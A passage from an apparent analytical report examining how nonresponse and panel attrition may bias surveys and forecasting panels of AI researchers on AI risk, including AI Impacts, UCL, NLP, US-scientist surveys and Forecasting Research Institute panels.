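Christiano admitted that he knew of no research that would help estimate the effect. Research on other surveys partly supports him. Topic interest had an effect of about 1.3 in the 2004 experiment, and Pew's phone poll got the proportion of registered voters right. But the same poll greatly overrepresented people who volunteer or contact officials, with implied values of k between 3 and 4, so effects above 2 do occur for traits closely related to willingness to take part. Worry about AI risk is probably less closely related to that willingness than volunteering is, at least when the invitation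 doesn't mention risk. The difference between academics and industry researchers is a poor guide to how worry affects participation, since it may come from workloads or employers' rules.

If 1.5 is a reasonable upper value, the first of the two main claims is robust but the second is not. The share giving at least 10 percent on the overall-impact question would be 29 percent instead of 38, still a large minority. But the share giving at least 5 percent would be 48 percent, so the median would fall below 5 percent. Christiano was defending only the claim about a large minority.

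He also pointed out that other errors are about as large. Question wording moved the share giving at least 10 percent from 38 to 51 percent. For nonresponse to produce the same difference, k would have to be 1.7.

Grace asked lilly why anyone should trust the survey less than the impression that most AI researchers aren't worried. That impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said the results didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. Christiano replied that the results did match his impressions of academic opinion. People choose their friends and colleagues, so neither impression comes from a better sample than the survey's.

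Lilly proposed writing to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying $100 to each one who answered. If 30 percent answered, this would cost $120,000, compared with about $139,000 for paying everyone who answered in 2023. Christiano agreed that a smaller sample with higher pay would be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. Doubling the response rate wouldn't remove the bias if worried researchers remained 1.5 times as likely to answer. But comparing the two groups of respondents would help detect it, because if the extra people were less worried, the ones still missing probably would be too. Grace's experience with $100 payments suggests that a 30 percent response rate might be hard to get.

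### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and 1,580 researchers answered. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

The response rate seems to have fallen by about half. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, the 2024 invitations went to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, fewer than 8 percent responded. This estimate is rough because "tens of thousands" is vague, and an exact rate would depend on how many of the addresses worked.

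The 2024 survey added a check on nonresponse by giving people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly explain why. Only 12 people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. They mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". This tiny informal poll is the basis for Grace's estimate that around 10 percent of nonrespondents might refuse because of their opinions.

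Applying that estimate to the 2023 survey changes the result only modestly. Suppose 10 percent of the nonrespondents refused for such reasons and would all have given less than 5 percent, while the other nonrespondents had the same views as respondents. The share giving at least 5 percent would fall from 57.8 to 53 percent. If the proportion were two in twelve, as in the poll itself, the share would fall to just under 50 percent. Two out of twelve is compatible with a true proportion from 2 to 48 percent, and the twelve were people willing to explain themselves, so the poll doesn't establish which figure is closer. AI Impacts also notes that "don't have time" is hard to interpret, since the same person might have found time for a subject that worried them more.

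A fall in the response rate also makes it harder to compare 2024 with earlier years, because different kinds of people may have skipped each round. Suppose that in both 2023 and 2024, 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If they were as likely as other researchers to answer in 2023 but a third more likely in 2024, their share of respondents would rise from 38 to 45 percent even if nobody had changed their mind.

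## Three researcher surveys with response rates below 10 percent

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk. The team and others have since used that figure to argue that extinction gets too much attention. The main problem with this argument is that a researcher's greatest worry doesn't show how likely that researcher thinks extinction is. The low response rate, between 4 and 8 percent depending on the definition, is a smaller problem, because existential risk would probably have been a rare answer even if everyone invited had responded.

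Two surveys from 2022, one of language-technology researchers and one of AI scientists in the United States, reached similarly small shares of their target groups. The scientific publisher IOP Publishing got a lower response rate in its email survey for *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), with 348 answers from the 30,570 researchers it contacted, or 1.1 percent.

### One survey, three response rates

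The UCL team drew its sampling frame from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 43,325 papers, with 165,226 authors in total, posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The team picked 99,516 of these authors at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders over about a month.

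| Who counts as having answered | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Everyone who completed the survey | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Everyone in the final analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent and label it RR6, the AAPOR rate that counts partial responses. Counting everyone who started the survey gives the same figure, so the label is correct only if all 2,277 people who left early had first answered enough questions to count as partial responses.

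AI Impacts, whose own survey the UCL team criticises, puts UCL's response rate at 4 percent and compares it with 15 percent for its 2023 survey. That comparison is also uneven, because the 4 percent counts only the people UCL analysed, while the 15 percent counts anyone who answered at least one question. Completed surveys were 13 percent of all addresses for AI Impacts and 5 percent for UCL. On any consistent definition, AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times UCL's, rather than the almost four times implied by 15 and 4 percent.

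AI Impacts also objects that UCL apparently excluded 20 percent of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Perhaps the survey software recorded people who clicked "no" as having finished. In that case the 1,058 excluded surveys were refusals, and 4.3 percent is the best of the three rates.

All three rates would be higher if UCL had excluded email addresses that no longer worked, but it doesn't report how many there were. In the 2022 survey of US scientists, 17 percent of the emails bounced. If the same share of UCL's emails bounced, excluding them would raise its rates to 9.2, 6.5 and 5.2 percent.

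The online description of the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), calls the survey the largest of AI researchers to date but gives no response rate.

### Who might be missing

Thirty percent of the people who started the UCL survey didn't complete it, compared with 5 percent for AI Impacts in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues don't say where in the survey people left. The question about the greatest worry was number 2.2, so if the numbering follows the order of the survey, many of those who left had probably already answered it. The team could compare their answers with those of the people who finished to find out whether leaving affected the 3 percent figure.

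UCL offered no payment, so under leverage-salience theory, interest in the topic had more influence over who responded. The survey came from a department that studies science and society, and it covered topics such as regulation, responsibility and the public's role in AI. It may have attracted researchers who already cared about AI's social effects and would name misuse or bias as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge they "can assume some self-selection bias", but they report no comparison with nonrespondents, although they could have made a basic one because they knew what everyone on their list had published.

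The survey was also available only in English. Of the respondents who named the country they work in, 11 percent named the UK and 8 percent named China, which probably understates China's share of AI authors.

About 3.4 percent of answers mentioned existential risk. If researchers who worry about this risk were half as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 6.6 percent, and if they were a third as likely, it would be just under 10 percent. The true share would be 20 percent only if they were a seventh as likely to answer.

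The respondents' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) suggest a tighter limit. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment (making AI do what people intend), and among those who disagreed, 1 percent did. If every nonrespondent thought AGI was inevitable and had the same worries as the respondents who agreed, the share of all those surveyed who worried most about these issues would still be only about 5 percent.

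Nonresponse could therefore have doubled or halved the 3 percent figure, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a large group of researchers whose greatest worry is extinction.

### What the 3 percent measures

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. One researcher sorted a tenth of these answers into 65 categories. The team then refined the list to 51 and coded every answer by hand, using up to three categories for each.

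With so many categories, each one is small. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent and misinformation with 8.8 percent. Existential risk came sixteenth. Some closely related worries had their own categories, including alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one of them. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more researchers worried about control or alignment than about existential risk.

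The UCL survey itself shows how much the task affects the result. The team also gave respondents a list of negative effects AI could have on people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. The table compares the most common choices, as reported by Tech Brew (2025), with the closest categories from the open question.

| Concern | Ticked it on the list | Named it as the greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
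| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 2.1% at most (fraud and security) |

The share of AI researchers who are concerned about privacy is surely higher than the 4 percent in the last column. That column's figure for existential risk shouldn't be read as the share who are concerned about it either, although the gap between the two measures may not be as large for every concern.

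### Why 3 percent and a 5 percent chance can both be true

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5 percent. A researcher could agree with that estimate but be 90 percent sure that AI will flood elections with false information. If asked for one worry, this researcher might well write "misinformation". If every researcher were like this one, AI Impacts would find a median of 5 percent and UCL would find that nobody worried most about existential risk. Someone else could put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and still worry about it most because it would be so bad.

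AI Impacts' own account fits this explanation. It says that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than human extinction.

A third question produced a much higher figure. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement takes less conviction than naming catastrophe as one's greatest worry. The experts were also a different group, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

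Nonresponse alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the UCL and AI Impacts surveys. About 38 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that they and the 3.4 percent in the UCL survey represent the same group of worried researchers. AI Impacts then had 0.61 worried respondents for each unworried one, about 17 times UCL's ratio of 0.035. If differences between the questions contributed nothing to this, worried researchers would have to be, for example, about four times as likely as others to answer AI Impacts and only a quarter as likely to answer UCL.

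A k of 1.5 in favour of worried researchers in the AI Impacts survey and 1.5 against them in the UCL survey would be more plausible. Together, these effects would explain a factor of 2.25, leaving a factor of nearly 8 due to differences in the questions and the lists of people invited.

### The language-technology researchers

Two years before the UCL survey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) about controversies in their field. Of the respondents who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

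The target group was everyone who had published at least two papers in three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which was 6,323 people by the organisers' count. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, or 5 percent of it. This isn't quite a response rate, because the organisers mostly advertised the survey instead of inviting people from a list, so nobody knows how many of the 6,323 heard about it. They used the ACL mailing list, Twitter, WeChat and Slack, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, and personally emailed 568 senior authors.

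Respondents were therefore people who had noticed the survey and chosen to take it. Thirty-seven percent heard about it on Twitter, and 76 percent used Twitter at least to follow others. Michael and colleagues call this probably one of the largest sources of bias. They also compared respondents with ACL members, a rough stand-in for the target group:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of ACL members |
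|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

Women made up 25 percent of respondents, roughly matching attendance at an earlier ACL conference. Michael and colleagues disclosed the imbalances in their sample, limited the results to the target group and published some answers by subgroup, but they didn't weight the results to correct for the imbalances. They argue that a sample tilted towards Twitter users may still be useful because the survey was partly meant to study the field's public debates, many of which take place on Twitter.

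The organisers promised each respondent a $10 donation to their choice of four charities. The choices suggest that the survey attracted people from more than one side of the debate about AI. About 165 people chose a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction from AI. Another 114 chose the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of that worry. However, a charity preference is only a weak sign of someone's views on AI, and these counts include people outside the target group.

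Women were more likely than average to find a catastrophe plausible (46 percent), as were people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53 percent). The subgroup figures allow a simple reweighting. If 46 percent of women agreed and women were a quarter of respondents, the figure for everyone else was about

(36 − 0.25 × 46) ÷ 0.75 = 33 percent

If women were really 35 percent of the target group, the corrected result would be

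0.35 × 46 + 0.65 × 33 ≈ 37 percent

The same method gives 30 percent for respondents who did not identify as part of a minority. No change in the share of minority researchers could therefore bring the total below 30 percent. (These calculations assume that each subgroup was equally likely to take a side.)

Region and Twitter use could matter more, because the imbalances are larger. If researchers in Asia and the Pacific were 20 points more likely than others to find a catastrophe plausible, weighting them correctly would raise the result to about 40 percent; if they were 20 points less likely, it would fall to 32 percent. If only half of the target group used Twitter, and users were 20 points more likely to agree, the survey would overstate agreement by about 5 points.

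These corrections don't account for any effect of people's opinions on whether they took part. If people who found a catastrophe plausible were 1.5 times as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be 27 percent. If everyone else were 1.5 times as likely to take part, it would be 46 percent. The share would fall below 10 percent only if people who found a catastrophe plausible were more than five times as likely to take part, which is hard to believe because the survey covered so many other subjects.

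The 36 percent agreed only that a catastrophe was plausible, which someone could do while putting its chance at 1 percent. Some other respondents said "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 percent understates serious concern about AI's negative effects.

Another result may show nonresponse bias more clearly. The survey also asked respondents to predict how others in the field would answer. On average, they predicted that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 percent did. Michael and colleagues attribute this gap to mistaken beliefs about the field. Part of it could also arise because researchers who believe in scaling were less likely to take the survey, but to explain the whole gap, they would have to have been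 only about a quarter as likely to take part as other researchers.

### The survey of US scientists

Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers at American institutions who had published AI papers from 2010 to 2020. Bao drew the sample from Web of Science, a database of academic articles, and included only corresponding authors (those whose contact details appear on the paper). Of the 35,833 addresses, 6,178 bounced. Of the remaining 29,655 people, 2,352 completed at least 80 percent of the 15-minute survey in March and April 2022, a response rate of 8 percent. Bao offered no payment.

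O'Donovan and colleagues describe their 7.6 percent as in line with Bao's rate. They infer that writing to all authors instead of only corresponding authors made little difference to response. But Bao's rate counts people who finished most of the survey and excludes dead addresses, while UCL's counts everyone who started and excludes no one from the denominator. UCL's rate would have been around 5 or 6 percent by Bao's method, assuming the same share of dead addresses. The surveys also differed in countries and number of reminders, so comparing them can't show how the choice of authors affected response.

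Bao checked for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after one, two or three reminders, on the assumption that late respondents resemble people who never respond. The groups didn't differ significantly in age, gender, job title or attention to the news. The last group had more engineers and fewer social scientists than the first, which suggests that social scientists were keener to take part. Bao concluded that the sample had no "overt self-selection biases".

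That conclusion is too strong, because everyone in the comparison eventually answered. Bao also reports no comparison of early and late respondents' views on AI's risks, which would have been the most useful test. The methods chapter describes no weighting. It compares respondents with American computer scientists on gender and race and finds only small differences, but fewer than half of the respondents worked in computer and information science.

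In the survey, scientists rated how likely various effects of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.0 for the benefits and 4.8 for the risks. In a 2020 survey, the American public rated the risks about the same but the benefits much lower. For example, scientists rated the chance that AI will improve people's health at 5.3, while the public rated it at 4.0.

Scientists who paid more attention to political news saw greater risks. Each extra point on a 5-point scale of attention went with 0.19 more points of perceived risk. If nonrespondents scored half a point lower on attention, the resulting bias would be tiny:

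0.92 × 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.09 points

Bao then used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a further analysis in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report its results, which differ from those in the dissertation.

| Group | View of AI | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article |
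|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low risks, high benefits | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High risks, low benefits | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Middling on both | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low on both | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The share of sceptical scientists fell by more than half in a new analysis of the same survey data. The dissertation had analysed scientists and the public separately, and Bao suggested combining them in future so that the groups would mean the same thing in both samples. The drop may have come from combining them. Nonresponse would need a k of about 2.5 to move the share as much. The finding that many scientists see both high risks and high benefits barely changed.

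None of this measures opinion on extinction. The risks on Bao's list were that AI would worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten liberties, take jobs and change what it means to be human. Whether a scientist falls in the "positive" or "sceptical" group therefore doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

### Using the 3 percent to argue against attention to extinction

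O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3 percent figure a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". In an article, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". By April 2026, Intelligibberish had turned the claim into a headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The article describes the survey question correctly but then describes the 3 percent as a share "of the people actually building the systems", although 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

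These claims have the same two kinds of problem as the 2023 claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction. They generalize from a small, self-selected group of respondents to all AI researchers, and they depart from the question respondents answered. Advocates shortened "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" to "extinction", and Intelligibberish's headline shortened "worry most" to "worry". The second change is more serious because it makes respondents who worry about extinction, but worry more about something else, appear not to worry about it at all.

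Nonresponse bias is less of a threat to the 3 percent figure than to "half". A k slightly above 1 is enough to overturn "half", but only an implausibly strong effect could turn 3 percent into a large minority. Anyone who dismisses AI Impacts' results because of 85 percent nonresponse should be at least as wary of a survey with more than 90 percent. If readers instead assume modest selection effects in one survey, they should assume the same in the other. Both main findings then hold, so a large minority of researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe, and few name it as their greatest worry.

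Dietterich objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts' questions promote the idea of an existential threat. The UCL team's open question avoids that objection and gives better evidence about what comes to researchers' minds first. But it has its own framing effect, since it makes people leave out all but one or two of their worries.

O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than "potential superintelligence". Yet half of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some respondents may have had something fairly ordinary in mind. Still, researchers' answers about their worries can't show that they reject the possibility of superintelligence.

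The policy recommendation also depends on the assumption that a risk deserves little attention if few experts rank it first. People don't usually treat risks that way. A homeowner who worries most about the mortgage may still buy fire insurance. By the same standard, several of the social risks that the UCL team wants policymakers to address would also deserve little attention, because only 4.5 percent of respondents named bias, 4.0 percent privacy and 3.8 percent inequality.

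## Forecasting panels and the people who leave between rounds

When a survey goes back to the same people, its average can change because they changed their minds or because some of them didn't answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better forecasts, has run two repeated exercises with AI experts. About half of the experts in its 2022 tournament left before the end. For the panel it started in 2025, it has reported changes in opinion only for people who answered both rounds. This restriction makes the reported changes much more trustworthy, but we still can't tell whether the people who skipped a round changed their minds in the same way.

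### An average that moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 AI researchers join a panel. Forty are worried and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and the other 60 put it at 2 percent. A year later the organisers ask again. Nobody has changed their mind, but while 36 of the 40 worried researchers answer, only 30 of the 60 unworried ones do, because the others have grown tired of the subject.

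| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 100 | 66 |
| Share worried | 40% | 55% |
| Mean chance of catastrophe | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| Median chance of catastrophe | 2% | 20% |

The organisers could announce that the median had risen tenfold in a year and that most AI researchers were now worried. The median rises this much because opinions on this panel fall into two clusters, and losing 34 people moves the median from one cluster to the other.

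The usual formula for nonresponse bias gives the error in the mean. The 34 people who left had given an average of 4.1 percent, so the bias is

0.34 × (11.8 − 4.1) ≈ 2.6 points

Unlike the organisers of a one-off survey, those running a panel know what the missing people thought a year ago, and most remedies for panel attrition rely on this.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to measure change only among people who answered both times. In the invented panel, those 66 people averaged 11.8 percent in both rounds, so the organisers would correctly report no change. The method assumes that the people who left would have changed their minds as much as the people who stayed.

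Organisers can also compare the first answers of leavers and stayers. In round 1, 12 percent of the leavers were worried, compared with 55 percent of the stayers, which is a clear warning that attrition could bias the later results.

They can then correct for the difference by weighting each stayer by one divided by that person's chance of staying, which they estimate from the first-round answers. A worried stayer counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11 people, and an unworried one as 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. This restores the original 40 worried and 60 unworried researchers, and the mean returns to 9.2 percent. Weighting assumes that a leaver would now give the same answers as stayers who answered similarly in round 1.

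That assumption fails if people leave because of something that happened after round 1. Suppose 20 of the 60 unworried researchers become worried during the year. All 20 answer again, but only 10 of the 40 who are still unworried do. The response rates and the leavers' first answers are the same as before.

| | Share worried, round 1 | Share worried, round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
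| People who answered twice | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| Weighted by chance of staying | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

Both methods exaggerate the change, and weighting does worse than the simple comparison.

Inviting a new random batch of researchers in round 2 would reveal this problem, provided they were as willing to join as the original members were. About 60 percent of the new batch would be worried, compared with 85 percent of the stayers. If worried researchers were twice as likely to join in the first place, the new batch would probably have the same slant. Newcomers also differ from stayers, who have answered the same questions before and may have thought about them more as a result. Survey researchers call this effect panel conditioning.

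Attrition affects standing panels of the general public too, including the one Pew uses for its surveys of Americans.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments). A call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a minimum commitment of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

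The organisers advertised on blogs and Twitter and contacted university departments, AI labs and organisations that work on existential risk. More than 500 people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. About 42 percent of the 80 experts they chose had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore volunteers from a fairly small community, and their forecasts can't represent those of AI researchers in general, however many of them stayed to the end.

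The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, read each other's arguments and revised their forecasts. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions of the tournament report, quotes a footnote on how many people completed all four stages.

| Group | Began | Completed all four stages | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
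| Experts in all fields | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Total | 169 | 111 | 34% |

(An account of the AI forecasts by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps the sizes of the two groups in its introduction, but it also lists forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.)

Experts made up 47 percent of the people who began the tournament but only 35 percent of those who finished. They saw more danger from AI than the other participants did, so a single average for everyone would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The institute avoided this by reporting the two groups separately.

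The reason so many experts left is less clear. Avital Morris and the institute describe the tournament as a "demanding multi-month marathon" for busy professionals, whereas superforecasters had already chosen to spend their spare time on forecasting. One participant who asked to withdraw wrote in an online comment that the team discussion had never got going and that it was tedious to reword the same scepticism about existential risk for question after question. If many sceptical experts left for that reason, those who stayed would be more worried on average than the original group, but one comment isn't enough evidence that they did.

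The organisers have first-stage forecasts from people who later left, so they could easily check for attrition bias by comparing the AI forecasts of the 41 experts who left with those of the 39 who stayed. The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, raised the question of attrition bias in its evaluation of the 2023 report. According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 journal version contains no formal analysis of the bias and discusses attrition more briefly than the earlier report.

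### How missing people moved the tournament's medians

The tournament's best-known result is its estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or reduce the population to below 5,000, by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. These medians include forecasts from people who left, since 88 superforecasters contributed and only 72 finished. Attrition therefore affected the medians less than the dropout rates suggest, although some of the forecasts may predate the team discussions.

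Only some of the participants answered the closing survey, so Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians for those people alone.

| Whose tournament forecasts | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered the extinction question | 0.38% (88 people) | 3% (29 people) |
| Only those who also answered the closing survey | 0.225% (78 people) | 2% (21 people) |

Both rows use the same forecasts, so the median fell from 3 to 2 percent only because eight experts are missing, not because anyone changed their mind. At least five of the eight must have put the risk at 3 percent or more, or the median couldn't have fallen below 3. This doesn't show that worried experts avoided the closing survey, because if eight of the 29 had skipped it at random, five or more would have come from the upper half almost 40 percent of the time.

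With 29 people, chance alone can easily move the median by a third. The gap between experts and superforecasters is more stable. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' among everyone who answered the question and about nine times among those who took the closing survey.

The choice of comparison group also affects how much the superforecasters' estimate appears to have risen by the closing survey. That survey asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and the superforecasters' median was 1 percent. Hadshar compares this with the 0.225 percent from the same people and concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. Compared with the headline figure of 0.38 percent, the estimate rose by a factor of only 2.6.

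The tournament's other main finding, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, was that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Attrition could hide some persuasion. If 41 of the 80 experts stopped revising their forecasts early on, and each of the other 39 lowered theirs by 2 points, the average for all 80 would fall by only about 1 point. But a large shift would still be visible after being halved. A bigger uncertainty is whether the people who left were easier or harder to persuade than those who stayed.

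In a forecasting tournament, it also matters whether the people who leave forecast better or worse than those who stay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more than experts. Researchers could use the same questions to check whether the people who left had made more accurate early forecasts than those who stayed.

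### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began LEAP, a three-year panel that asks experts for new forecasts about AI in regular waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The institute looked for prominent people instead of drawing a random sample. They included highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute also added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

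LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of people in each group who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The table compares these numbers with the panel's membership as the institute described it that November, so the percentages are approximate.

| Group | Members | Answered wave 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% |
| Industry professionals | 76 | 57 | 75% |
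| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 73% |

That rate is far better than in any of the email surveys of researchers, but it counts only people who had already agreed to join. If a quarter of the experts the institute approached had accepted, for example, the 277 would be about 20 percent of those approached.

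Industry professionals were the least likely of the experts to answer. This should have little effect on the averages, because the institute found hardly any differences between the four expert groups. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But as with the demographic checks in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, similar averages across occupations don't show that people who skipped a wave agree with those who answered.

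Experts disagree enough that attrition could shift the median forecast. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave 30 percent or less, and another quarter gave at least 81 percent. If the most sceptical quarter stopped answering, the median would probably rise well above 60 percent even if no one changed their forecast.

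### How LEAP reports a change of opinion

In wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from wave 1 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panel members divided their probability among the levels of a scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

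The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the change for the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both waves, a change in respondents cannot explain either rise.

Across all experts, the published average probability that AI would be at least a technology of the century rose from 63 percent in the first report to 70 percent in the second. Some of that rise could come from differences in which experts answered each wave.

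The 264 people are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters on the panel. The rest haven't necessarily left, since someone who missed wave 8 may answer wave 9. Could their absence have changed the result? If about a third of the experts were missing, they would have to have lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.4 points to cancel the rise of 0.2 among the others:

0.67 × 0.20 − 0.33 × 0.40 ≈ 0

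That would be a fall twice as large as the rise among the people who stayed, so the direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is less certain. If the missing experts hadn't changed their views, the rise for the whole group would be only 0.13. Among the people who answered twice, 15 percent moved up by more than a point and 11 percent moved down by more than a point.

Attrition could later affect whether one of the panel's own forecasts comes true. Wave 8 also included a question on the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Suppose that 135 of 300 members come to believe AGI exists. If 80 percent of them are still taking part, but only 60 percent of the other 165 are, the vote would be 108 to 99 in favour, even though most of the original members disagreed. The institute could prevent this by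 asking former members to vote as well, or by fixing the weight of each group in advance.

### Experts who left halfway through a survey

People can also leave between two sets of questions in a single survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. The survey asked participants to rate nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage and then rate the statements again. Only 87 of them got past the passage to the final third of the survey.

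Field assigned the passages at random. Three discussed the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people quit. If 14 worried people and 14 sceptics read an alarming passage, and five of the sceptics quit in annoyance, the share of worried people rises from 50 to 61 percent. The passage then appears to have persuaded people even if no one changed their mind. Field found only a slight shift towards concern after the reading, too small to establish any effect, so there is no striking result that attrition might explain.

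Field doesn't compare the 24 people who left with those who stayed, although many of the 24 had presumably rated the statements once before leaving. He acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and he splits the sample into academics, industry staff and safety researchers to reduce the problem. That split probably omits most of those who left, because about 25 people seem to have left before they could state their occupation. The published shares (66.3, 16.3 and 9.3 percent, plus 8.1 percent in other jobs) match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, which add up to 86 rather than the 111 given beside the chart.

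The 78 percent who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks would remain a majority whatever the people who left thought. Even if that figure came only from the 87 who stayed, and all 24 leavers disagreed, 61 percent of the 111 would still agree. The 979 people who never answered matter much more. Counting them would remove the majority only if people who agreed were more than 3.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else. A difference that large is unlikely among the conference authors, but Field also recruited fellows from an AI safety programme, so the exact percentage shouldn't be applied to AI experts in general.

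### A test of who left

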